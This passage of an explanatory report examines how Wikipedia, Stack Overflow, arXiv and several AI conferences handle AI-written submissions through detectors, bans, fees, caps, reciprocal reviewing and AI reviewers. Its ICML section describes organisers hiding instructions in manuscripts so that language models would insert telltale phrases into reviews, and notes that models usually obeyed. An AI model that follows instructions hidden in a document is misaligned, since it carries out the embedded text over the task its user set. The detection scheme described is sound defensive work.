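| 5% | 68% |

In the last row, 50 of the 1,000 articles are by AI, and the spotter catches 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 human articles. Patrollers who check only suspicious articles do better, because AI text is more common among those.

Software can have a much lower error rate. In an early survey, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles, so up to a fifth of those flags may have been false. According to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), Pangram's developers report a false positive rate of about one in 10,000 for their detector. Even at that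 rate, the result depends heavily on how people use the tool.

In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required people to write the text of submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. They could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers ran the submissions, 969 by their main count, through the AI-text detector Pangram. It splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word.

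NeurIPS (2026) found that 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. The organisers worried that a long window could count as AI-written because of a few sentences, so they tried again with windows of about 100 words:

| Window size | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

With a 90% cut-off, the larger windows marked 42.7% of the papers as suspect, while the smaller ones marked 12.7% of the same papers. The smaller windows also missed more AI text. When the organisers tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the larger windows, but only seven scored 90% or more with the smaller ones. No setting gives the true number of AI-written papers, and the organisers chose one that would miss some authors who had broken the rules.

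They rejected 178 papers outright, 77 of them because of the score alone. The other 101 rejections also relied on other evidence. Of these papers, 79 scored at least 80% and had an author who had sent in several solo papers or had another paper rejected. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or left the question unanswered. Authors whose papers were rejected outright ordinarily could not appeal, but authors could save another 123 papers by showing a version history.

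Some of the rejected authors may have been innocent. Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, a score of 50% or more. But a true error rate as high as 1.9% could still produce no errors in 159 papers, and 1.9% of the 969 papers is 18. The number of innocent authors rejected is probably much smaller, given Pangram's record elsewhere and the stricter settings that NeurIPS used. Old papers can't show how the detector treats a person who wrote a draft and then had AI polish it heavily. The organisers tested such cases with only ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of the uses that the rules allowed.

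*An analysis of AI-generated content* notes that Pangram measures only style, so even a perfectly accurate result wouldn't show who did the research. NeurIPS's organisers accept that some authors use AI responsibly and check every line, but decided that reviewers shouldn't have to work out which authors do.

People who are falsely accused can find it hard to clear their names. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly their own work. Two formal complaints failed. This is one side of the story, but few people keep evidence that they wrote something themselves. A version history helps, and NeurIPS expects authors to keep one routinely in future, though an AI system could presumably fake one before long.

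### Which rules save moderators work

The rules differ in what a checker has to establish and in who does the rest of the work:

| Rule | What the checker has to establish | Who does the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow's ban | AI wrote the post | Moderators, including on appeal |
| Wikipedia's speedy deletion | Nobody reviewed the AI text before posting it | An administrator, briefly |
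| Wikipedia's 2026 ban | AI wrote or rewrote the text | Editors |
| Presumptive removal | The contributor has a history of AI use | Whoever restores the text |
| Wiki Education's check | The author can't support flagged claims | The author |
| NeurIPS's position-paper rule | AI wrote much of the paper | Authors in borderline cases |

Stack Overflow's ban is the clearest case of judging a text by its origin, because it applies even to correct answers. Wikipedia's 2026 ban is almost as strict, but the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions and tells editors to consider whether the text meets the content policies. Wiki Education mostly judges whether a reader can check the text, and uses its origin only to decide which text to examine. Wikipedia has also applied a checkability rule to OKA, an organisation whose translators use AI. Editors block a translator who receives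 four correct warnings within six months for text that fails verification, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. arXiv's penalties for unchecked AI text also punish carelessness more than AI use.

A rule about origin saves time only if disputes are rare. Suppose it takes d minutes to judge who wrote a text and c minutes to check whether it is right. If a share a of authors dispute the verdict and each dispute takes h minutes, the ban saves time when

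d + a × h < c

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two minutes to judge whether an answer was written by AI, 15 to check its accuracy and an hour to settle each dispute. The ban then saves time as long as fewer than about 22% of authors object. This comparison suggests why a ban suits long expert answers better than short ones that a reader can test by running the code. It leaves out the harm to people who are wrongly accused of using AI and don't appeal.

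None of the communities has published moderators' hours before and after a rule, so the savings mostly have to be inferred. Presumptive removal and Wiki Education's check probably save the most moderators' time per text, because they require the person who wants to keep the text to read it. Speedy deletion saves a week of discussion on each page that qualifies. Stack Overflow's ban spared moderators from judging thousands of answers, but it also led to appeals, a strike and a long argument about statistics. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that safeguards move labour and errors around, and that adopting a policy doesn't show that it deters anyone.

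### Telling a working ban from an emptier site

By mid-2023 Stack Exchange believed that AI-written posts had been falling continuously since ChatGPT's release and were already rare. The bans may have worked, but people may also have tired of pasting chatbot answers into the sites or become better at hiding them. Many programmers had also stopped asking questions there.

Stack Overflow received around 200,000 questions a month at its peak, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. If questions fall by 90% and AI writes the same share of the answers as before, moderators will remove 90% fewer AI answers even if the ban deters nobody.

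Stack Overflow's ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing the site before and after December 2022. Looking at questions and answers separately helps. The ban mainly affected people writing answers, while someone who gets help from a chatbot never posts a question. A fall in questions is therefore mostly a sign that people are leaving for chatbots. Answers then fall too because there are fewer questions to answer, a point users made when the company blamed suspensions for the loss of frequent answerers.

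*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months. This is also good evidence that chatbots drew people away, though it doesn't rule out a small contribution from the ban.

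To isolate the ban's effect, researchers need to compare Stack Overflow with a site whose users had the same chatbots but no ban. *Unraveling the Impact* uses Reddit as the comparison and finds that people on Stack Overflow wrote their answers differently after the ban. So the ban seems to have changed behaviour, but a change in writing style doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate or moderators had less to do. The other Stack Exchange sites might allow a better test, because they have similar rules and software but their communities made their own decisions about AI.

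Wikipedia has lost far fewer readers. Its human traffic fell by 8% while visits from AI systems grew, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wales called the drop significant but not catastrophic, and the site is funded by donations. The drop could still leave fewer people to check articles, because Wikipedia's editors start out as readers, and people who get its contents from a chatbot never see the edit button.

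Anyone running a ban should therefore track AI removals per thousand new posts rather than total removals. That rate can also mislead, because it falls when people stop posting AI text or when they disguise it better. To tell the two apart, the site can thoroughly recheck a random sample of unflagged posts. If they are no better than unflagged posts from before the ban, the ban isn't protecting readers, however few AI posts moderators find. A ban is also failing if many suspended people win their appeals, or if disputes take up the hours it was meant to save.

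## Rationing and charging submissions

A ban on AI text works only if somebody can tell where a text came from. An institution can avoid this problem by making every submission harder or more expensive to send, whoever wrote it. It can limit submissions per person, charge a fee, require submitters to review other submissions, or suspend people who send careless work. These measures work best if they keep out a larger share of the flawed arguments than of the sound ones.

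### How a fee can deter flawed work

Someone will submit an argument when

chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > fee + cost of production

Suppose acceptance is worth 100 points to an author, and reviewers accept 60% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. Before subtracting the effort of writing, submitting a sound paper is worth 60 points on average and submitting a flawed one 20. If writing either kind takes 30 points of effort, only the sound paper is worth writing, and the journal doesn't need a fee to deter flawed ones.

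AI pushes the cost of producing a paper towards zero. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. When papers cost so little to produce, even flawed ones are worth submitting if there is no fee. A fee between 20 and 60 would deter only the flawed ones.

AI can also make flawed papers look better. If polish raises their chance of acceptance from 20% to 50%, the fee has to be between 50 and 60, because 45 would deter nobody and 65 would deter everybody. To set the fee, the journal has to guess what acceptance is worth to its authors.

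A fee works if it deters flawed papers but not sound ones. The width of the range of fees that do this is the value of acceptance multiplied by the difference between a sound paper's chance of acceptance and a flawed one's. If reviewers can't tell the two apart, that difference is zero and no fee will work, so a fee can make good checking more effective but can't replace it.

Authors also differ in how much they want to be published. If the fee is 55, someone who needs a paper for a job and values acceptance at 200 will submit a polished but flawed paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, because the expected value is 100. Someone with a sound paper and a 60% chance, who values acceptance at 80, will stay away because the expected value is only 48. A fee therefore selects for eagerness as well as quality, which is a problem if the most eager authors are the ones whose employers count papers.

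Rejected authors can pay again to submit elsewhere. If every journal charges the same fee and has the same standards, an author needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, where p is the chance of acceptance. At a fee of 30, a sound paper costs an average of 50 in total and an unpolished flawed one costs 150, which is more than acceptance is worth. A polished flawed paper costs only 60, so its author will keep submitting it.

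### Fees and refundable deposits

A fee wrongly excludes mostly people who can't afford it. Two six-hour reviews at $50 an hour would cost $600, or 40 times the $15 it cost to generate a paper. A rich university would pay that for its staff, but a student or an independent researcher may not be able to. Waivers help, but somebody has to check who qualifies, and an author who doesn't qualify can get a waiver by adding a co-author who does.

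A fee may also be too small to deter people. Lawsuits by people without lawyers nearly doubled in US federal courts despite the $405 filing fee, which is small compared with the many thousands of dollars they may hope to win.

One way to protect newcomers is to charge only people who submit more than one paper. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, announced a fee of $100 per paper, waived if none of the authors appeared on any other submission. A research group could avoid the fee by listing each member on only one paper, but its members would then give up credit for their work on the others.

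A deposit works differently from a fee because authors get it back if they succeed. If the journal keeps a deposit D whenever it rejects a paper, submitting is worthwhile when

p × V > (1 − p) × D

where V is the value of acceptance. With the same invented figures, the most an author would pay or risk is:

| | Sound paper | Flawed paper | Polished flawed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 20% | 50% |
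| Highest fee worth paying | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Highest deposit worth risking | 150 | 25 | 100 |

Any deposit between 100 and 150 would deter submission of even the polished flawed papers, but not the sound ones. That leaves five times as much room for error in setting the amount as the fee does. But authors have to put up more money in advance, and 40% of those with sound papers lose it.

British parliamentary elections have a gentler rule, under which candidates pay a £500 deposit and get it back if they win more than 5% of the vote. A serious candidate can therefore lose the election and keep the money. A journal could likewise return the deposit for any competent paper, even one it rejects. Suppose reviewers judge 2% of sound papers and 40% of polished flawed ones careless, and those papers lose their deposits. A deposit of 130 would then cost an average of 2.6 for a sound paper and 52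 for a flawed one, which is more than the 50 the flawed paper's author can expect to gain.

It is hard to decide what counts as careless. Authors will dispute the loss of a large deposit, and a journal that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find fault. Authors can also use AI to remove the faults that would lose them the deposit. This may make their papers sounder, as the deposit is meant to, or it may only make them look sounder.

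### Postage paid in computing time

E-mail had the same problem decades ago, because a spammer could send a million messages for almost nothing. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, worked on this principle.

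If the puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who sends 50 messages a day uses about eight minutes of computing time and hardly notices. A spammer with one computer would need almost four months to send a million messages. But spammers often use hijacked computers, and 10,000 of them could send the million messages in 17 minutes.

In *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton examined the economics of making email senders solve a computational puzzle. They could not find a suitable level of difficulty, because a puzzle hard enough to stop spam would also have stopped many legitimate senders. Honest mailing lists and people with slow computers would have suffered most.

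Computational postage suits AI arguers even less well, because they already use a lot of computing power on each argument. The system that wrote 100 papers used 11.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or 114 million per paper. A puzzle that cost a few cents to solve would make no difference to the system's owner, and one that cost $100 would work much like a $100 fee, except that nobody would receive the money.

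### Limits on how much each person can submit

A *submission cap* limits how many items one person may submit in a given period. Setting the cap doesn't require estimating what acceptance is worth, and rich authors can't simply pay to exceed it.

A cap on submissions makes authors choose among their own papers. If the cap is two, someone with two sound papers and two flawed ones will probably submit the sound ones, but someone with a hundred flawed papers will still submit two of them. The cap therefore raises the share of sound papers most when prolific authors have a few good papers among many weak ones and can tell which are which.

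arXiv has allowed each person two new submissions per calendar month since 1 October 2026. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the count covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but it leaves out papers that a co-author submits. A limit of three active submissions at a time has applied since 2024. Previously, moderators used their discretion to restrain people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice with AI should be.

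The case for the cap depends on who creates the most work for moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other authors' papers for days or weeks (Gault, 2026). If he is right, a limit per person would restrict the authors who cause these delays.

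The cap is also easy to evade. According to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably have different co-authors submit their papers. Five people taking turns can submit ten papers a month. The owner of the system that wrote 100 papers in nine and a half days would need 50 willing submitters to post them all in one month. But new accounts have been harder to get since January, when new authors began to need an endorsement from an established author.

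People who work alone can't take turns with anyone. Someone who finishes a thesis and wants to post three papers at once has to wait, and a wrongly rejected paper uses up half its author's monthly allowance. Avasthi (2026) objects more generally that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' available time. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from one result to the next in days.

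She is right about how arXiv chose the limit, but removing it wouldn't give the moderators any more time. Papers would wait in a queue, including those by people who submit one a year. Two a month is 24 a year, more than most researchers can write or properly check. The objection will grow stronger if AI helps people produce sound work much faster, as well as flawed work, since the cap limits both.

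### What arXiv's October count can show

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, as Times Higher Education reported. This was 4.4% more than in September. It is tempting to conclude that the cap failed, but the comparison is weak for several reasons.

October may be a busier month than September. In 2024 arXiv's submissions rose by about 17% from September to October. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought the October total to about 47,000, so the cap could have kept out 5,000 papers and October would still have set a record. That estimate is weak, though, because it relies on only one earlier year.

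STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, may also explain part of that month's rise, because it required authors to submit their papers to arXiv before its deadline of 2 November. STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, while arXiv's total rose by 1,789 from September to October. Many of those authors would have used arXiv anyway, though, and some had probably submitted their papers earlier.

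The total number of papers is also the wrong measure of whether the cap reduced moderators' workload. If a few people had been taking most of the moderators' time, the cap could reduce that workload even as the total grew. arXiv could test this by counting moderators' hours, support tickets, and papers from people who used to submit more than two a month. It could also check whether those people's co-authors had suddenly started submitting.

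October's submissions do show that the cap hasn't brought arXiv back to its volume of a year or two ago, but it was never likely to. Suppose that out of 100 submitters, 80 send one paper a month, 15 send two and five send six. A cap of two a month would cut the total from 140 papers to 120, or by 14%. At arXiv's recent growth of about 40% a year, the total would be back to 140 in about five months.

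### Counting the people who get the credit

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has a cap that is harder to evade. In July 2025 it announced that, from September, each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) could submit at most six grant applications a year. It said some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round, and that AI might have written some of these applications.

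The person who submits a paper to arXiv only has to upload it, so co-authors lose nothing by taking turns submitting. But a principal investigator controls the grant, and the NIH counts an application against every principal investigator named on it. To get around the NIH's limit, a scientist has to let a colleague be named principal investigator instead. Some will do this, but they have to trust the colleague with control of the grant.

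The cap wrongly excludes people with several good projects and little luck. If each application has a 20% chance of success, six applications give a 74% chance of at least one grant. At 10% each, six give only a 47% chance, and an applicant would need 12 to get above 70%. So the cap hurts honest applicants most when money is scarce, which is also when they have the most reason to apply often.

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, introduced two limits for 2027, when its submissions more than doubled. No one may be an author on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The second limit lets newcomers submit a paper but stops anyone from submitting many without a qualified co-author.

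The limit of 20 affects few people directly, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The one-paper limit matters more. According to ICLR, about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and the rest did about half as well as papers whose authors included a member of the programme committee. About 40% of the submissions without a qualified reviewer had an author who had submitted more than one such paper. The rule could therefore have affected about 8% of all submissions, though it would still have allowed some of them.

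ICLR's organisers concede that the rule will affect established researchers from other fields and junior authors with a backlog of good papers. The rule also gives people a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a co-author when that reviewer did none of the work, a practice called gift authorship. The 20-paper limit is partly a defence against this, because a reviewer can lend their name to at most 20 papers.

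### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC 2027 asks for a 20 to 30 minute video with every paper. Making the video takes time, but it should take less time for authors who understand their work. STOC also limits each author to five papers and publishes every submission with the authors' names. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says the worry is that authors will use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the problem or the solution.

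STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in the video and give the talk in person. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, and STOC promises to keep the video private. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

In the fee model's terms, suppose the video takes effort worth 10 points for an author who understands the paper and 55 for one who has to learn it first. If acceptance is worth 100 points and reviewers accept the first author's paper 60% of the time and the second's 50%, only the first author gains by submitting. That author's expected gain is 60 points minus 10, or 50. With a fee of 55 instead of the video, it would be only 5.

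The advantage disappears if someone can read out an AI-written script. A live conversation would be harder to fake but would take more of the reviewers' time. The video may also put off authors who are uncomfortable on camera or speak little English, though STOC considers requests for exceptions to any of its rules. An author who understands a paper can also still be wrong, and may fluently explain a flawed proof.

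Watching the videos would be manageable, though reviewing the papers will take far longer. Watching all 1,665 videos once, at an average of 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the programme committee's 99 members.

Publishing the submissions puts authors' reputations at stake. This should make established researchers more careful, but they already had reputations to protect. STOC's organisers worry more about newcomers who don't know the community's standards, and an embarrassing paper may not bother someone with no standing in the field.

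Earlier editions of STOC drew about 800 papers. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules in place, STOC received more than 1,600. Submissions to two other theory conferences had risen less, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS.

This doesn't mean the rules attracted papers or had no effect. STOC's deadline was later than those of SODA and ITCS, and AI systems improved quickly during 2026. Without the limit of five there might have been 2,000 papers. Papers also count as withdrawn if they have no video, and videos were due two weeks after the papers, so reviewers may have fewer than 1,665 to read. A better test will be to compare how many flawed papers STOC's reviewers found, and how long they took, with earlier years.

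### Temporary bans

A ban for careless work is like a fee charged only to authors who are caught. Since May 2026 arXiv has suspended authors for a year when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI system wrote. The evidence is invented references or leftover chatbot remarks, much the same as under Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule. According to 404 Media, Dietterich reasons that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". A moderator therefore needs to find only one clear fault, not assess the whole argument.

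Authors can appeal. After the year ends, arXiv may still require their new work to pass peer review before accepting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this restriction typically ends after three such papers. Until then, journals and conferences do part of arXiv's checking.

How well the ban deters authors depends on how many offenders arXiv catches. Suppose an author would lose 200 points from a year's ban, and arXiv catches 5% of offenders. The expected penalty is 10 points, which won't deter someone who expects to gain 50 from a flawed paper. To deter that person, arXiv would have to catch more than 25% of offenders or make the ban much harsher.

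In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says that if arXiv pursues only a few manuscripts with invented references, authors have little reason to stop submitting them. One study estimated that thousands of these manuscripts would appear on arXiv each year. Someone has to judge each case and answer the appeals. If there were 3,000 cases and each took two hours, arXiv would need about three full-time staff for this alone.

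The ban can also punish people who weren't careless themselves, because arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. It makes exceptions for people who didn't consent to being listed, and it wouldn't suspend a whole collaboration of thousands. But a student whose supervisor pasted in an invented reference could be banned for a year, at a stage when that matters a great deal.

As on Wikipedia, authors can evade the rule by deleting the stray remarks and using a program to confirm that each reference exists. Sigurðsson says detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI systems change and authors react to arXiv's measures.

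A ban also depends on the offender wanting to come back under the same name, which is one reason it doesn't apply straightforwardly to an AI system in training.

### Making authors review

Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to review papers too. Unlike a submission fee, it directly supplies hours of checking. A paper that receives four reviews of three hours each takes 12 hours to review. If every paper's authors did 12 hours of reviewing in return, the load would stay at 1 however many papers arrived.

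Conferences usually ask for less than this. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required each paper in 2026 to nominate a qualified reviewer, usually one of its authors. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that anyone with four or more papers also had to serve as a reviewer or in another organising role. One person could be the nominated reviewer for several papers. If 800 people are the nominated reviewers for 1,000 papers and each paper needs four reviews, each person has to write five. If the same people submit twice as many papers, each has to write ten. A fixed duty per person therefore doesn't keep up when AI lets each person submit more, so the duty has to grow with the number of papers.

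The rule can exclude newcomers who have no qualified co-author, and people whose circumstances leave them no time to review. ICML therefore granted exemptions. Submitters can easily evade the duty through gift authorship or by having an AI system write their reviews.

ICML enforces its reviewing rules mainly by rejecting reviewers' own papers. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can do this when reviewers miss deadlines, write poor reviews or break the rules on AI, regardless of how good their papers are. The rejection also penalizes every co-author of those papers.

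### ICML's marked manuscripts

Reviewers for ICML 2026 worked under one of two policies. One prohibited language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers stated which policies they would accept, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work without it. According to leimao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, authors who insisted on reviews without AI had to be willing to write their own reviews without it.

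To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each manuscript that a language model would see but a person reading the PDF wouldn't. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the manuscript to a language model and copied its answer. Someone then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction.

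Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report the results:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke the ban on AI | 795 |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Of these, nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration | 398 |
| Papers rejected as a result | 497 |

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers did not judge whether the reviews were bad. Their first announcement linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers who had broken the rule. A correction a week later reduced that number to 398, because the other 108 weren't nominated reviewers for active papers. Those 108 had no paper to lose under this rule, but ICML deleted their offending reviews.

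This is much better evidence than a score from an AI-text detector. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any review under the ban. But the method misses many AI-written reviews. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the output. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so the people it caught were probably the most careless.

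The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. Among reviews by people who had promised not to use it, the share caught must have been higher than 1%, and that doesn't count any cheating that went undetected.

Enforcement also created work for area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. ICML deleted the offending reviews, along with all the reviews by 51 people who had used AI in more than half of theirs, and the area chairs had to look for replacements. The conference also had little leverage left over reviewers whose papers it had rejected, and the organisers warned that these reviewers might stop responding.

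### Whether forced reviewers review well

A threat to reviewers' own papers can make them submit reviews on time, but it gives them little reason to look for subtle mistakes. Organisers can easily see that a review is late or only two lines long, but not that the reviewer skipped the proof. Someone who reviews only to save their own paper does best to write the quickest review that looks acceptable, and AI makes such reviews easy to produce.

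ICML's figures don't show whether reviewers who were required to serve behave worse than volunteers. Nominated reviewers for active papers made up 79% of those caught using AI after agreeing not to. If they also made up 79% of all the reviewers who had agreed, they were no more likely to cheat than the rest. Reviewers who used AI may also still have reviewed well.

Inexperience is probably less of a problem than lack of interest. In an experiment at ICML 2020, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues recruited reviewers from outside the usual pool, selected the promising ones and guided them through the process. Senior committee members rated their reviews higher than those of the regular reviewers. But these recruits had volunteered and been selected for promise, and a rule that requires every author to review can't ensure either.

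Rewards may improve reviews where threats don't. ICML gave free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers, which gives people a reason to do more than the minimum, provided that area chairs can recognise a good review. A conference could compare volunteers with conscripts by sending both groups the same papers, some with known flaws, and counting how many flaws each group finds. If conscripts find half as many, the organisers should count an hour of their time as about half an hour of a volunteer's when they estimate the reviewing load.

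## Letting AI systems do the first check

A conference short of careful reviewers can now also get fast, inexpensive reviews from an AI system. In 2025 AAAI gave one AI-written review to every paper that reached full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing, which would otherwise have cost under $23,000. One more human review of every paper, at six hours each, would have taken about 138,000 hours.

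### Inside the AAAI pilot

The system gave a language model each paper as a PDF and as converted text. The model reviewed the paper in five stages, covering how it framed its problem (its "story"), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. At each stage, the model had the results of the earlier ones. It could also run Python code to test calculations and search the web for related work.

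The system then compiled a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. Software screened the final reviews for problems such as clues to the authors' identities, and people looked at its findings. The organisers had also inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before letting the rest go ahead.

AAAI labelled the AI reviews and put each one next to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewers. The pilot therefore showed that AI can produce reviews in bulk, but it didn't reduce the human workload. If three people each spent ten minutes reading every AI review, the pilot added about 11,500 hours of reading.

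Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared it with a single request to review the paper:

| Kind of planted error | Caught by a single request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
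| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system caught 64% of the planted errors, about twice the share human reviewers caught in the planted-error experiments at medical journals, though the errors were of different kinds. The test scored only whether the system caught the planted error, with no penalty for false complaints. The system also left some errors it had found out of its final review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

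### What readers made of the reviews

AAAI asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. It got 5,834 responses, and respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews led by 0.67 points on identifying technical errors and by 0.61 on raising points the reader hadn't considered. The human reviews scored higher on not dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38), avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22) and avoiding unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

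Answering was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors have an obvious reason to resent human reviewers, whose scores can get a paper rejected, while the AI reviews had no scores. Consistent with this, authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

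Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Nearly as many (47%) agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### Judging the criticisms one at a time

A popular review can still be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

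| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models roughly tied with that reviewer. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and a person who lists every small query after the main objections lowers their own percentage. The limit therefore probably helped the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim and colleagues see it as a handicap and it did reduce the total amount of useful criticism. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers and 259 from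 GPT-5.2, so an author still got about twice as much first-rate criticism from the best human reviewer.

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear. Many of the AI reviewers' errors came from losing track of material in a long paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction and explained it over several lines. The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers' criticisms showed ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that physicists at CERN ordinarily keep within their collaboration. The physicists can answer such a criticism in a sentence, but an editor from another field might take it seriously.

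The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of AI–AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of human–human pairs. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, less than the 61% expected if each had found its 27% independently.

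One AI reviewer adds about as much breadth to a human panel as another person would, while a second and third AI reviewer add less. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and 82% of those were correct.

### Errors that are known to be there

Kim and colleagues measured whether AI criticisms are good, but not whether an AI reviewer notices that a paper is wrong. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited 133 published AI papers so that their evidence no longer supported their claims. In one, they changed the claim that a system "outperforms text-only baselines" to say that it outperforms all existing models. In others, they weakened a result that the conclusion depended on. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as switching between British and American spelling.

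Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve AI reviewing setups. None changed its score, tone or attention to soundness significantly more in response to the broken logic than to the harmless changes. The method could have detected a reaction, because it did when they tested it on simulated reviews that mentioned the flaws.

The models were old, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and some edits were so slight that a human reviewer might not have lowered the score either. The AAAI system later caught two-thirds of the planted story errors, though that test measured only whether the review mentioned the error. The earlier result is still a good reason to run the same experiment on any model before relying on it, because the reviews would have looked normal to someone who hadn't seen both versions of the paper.

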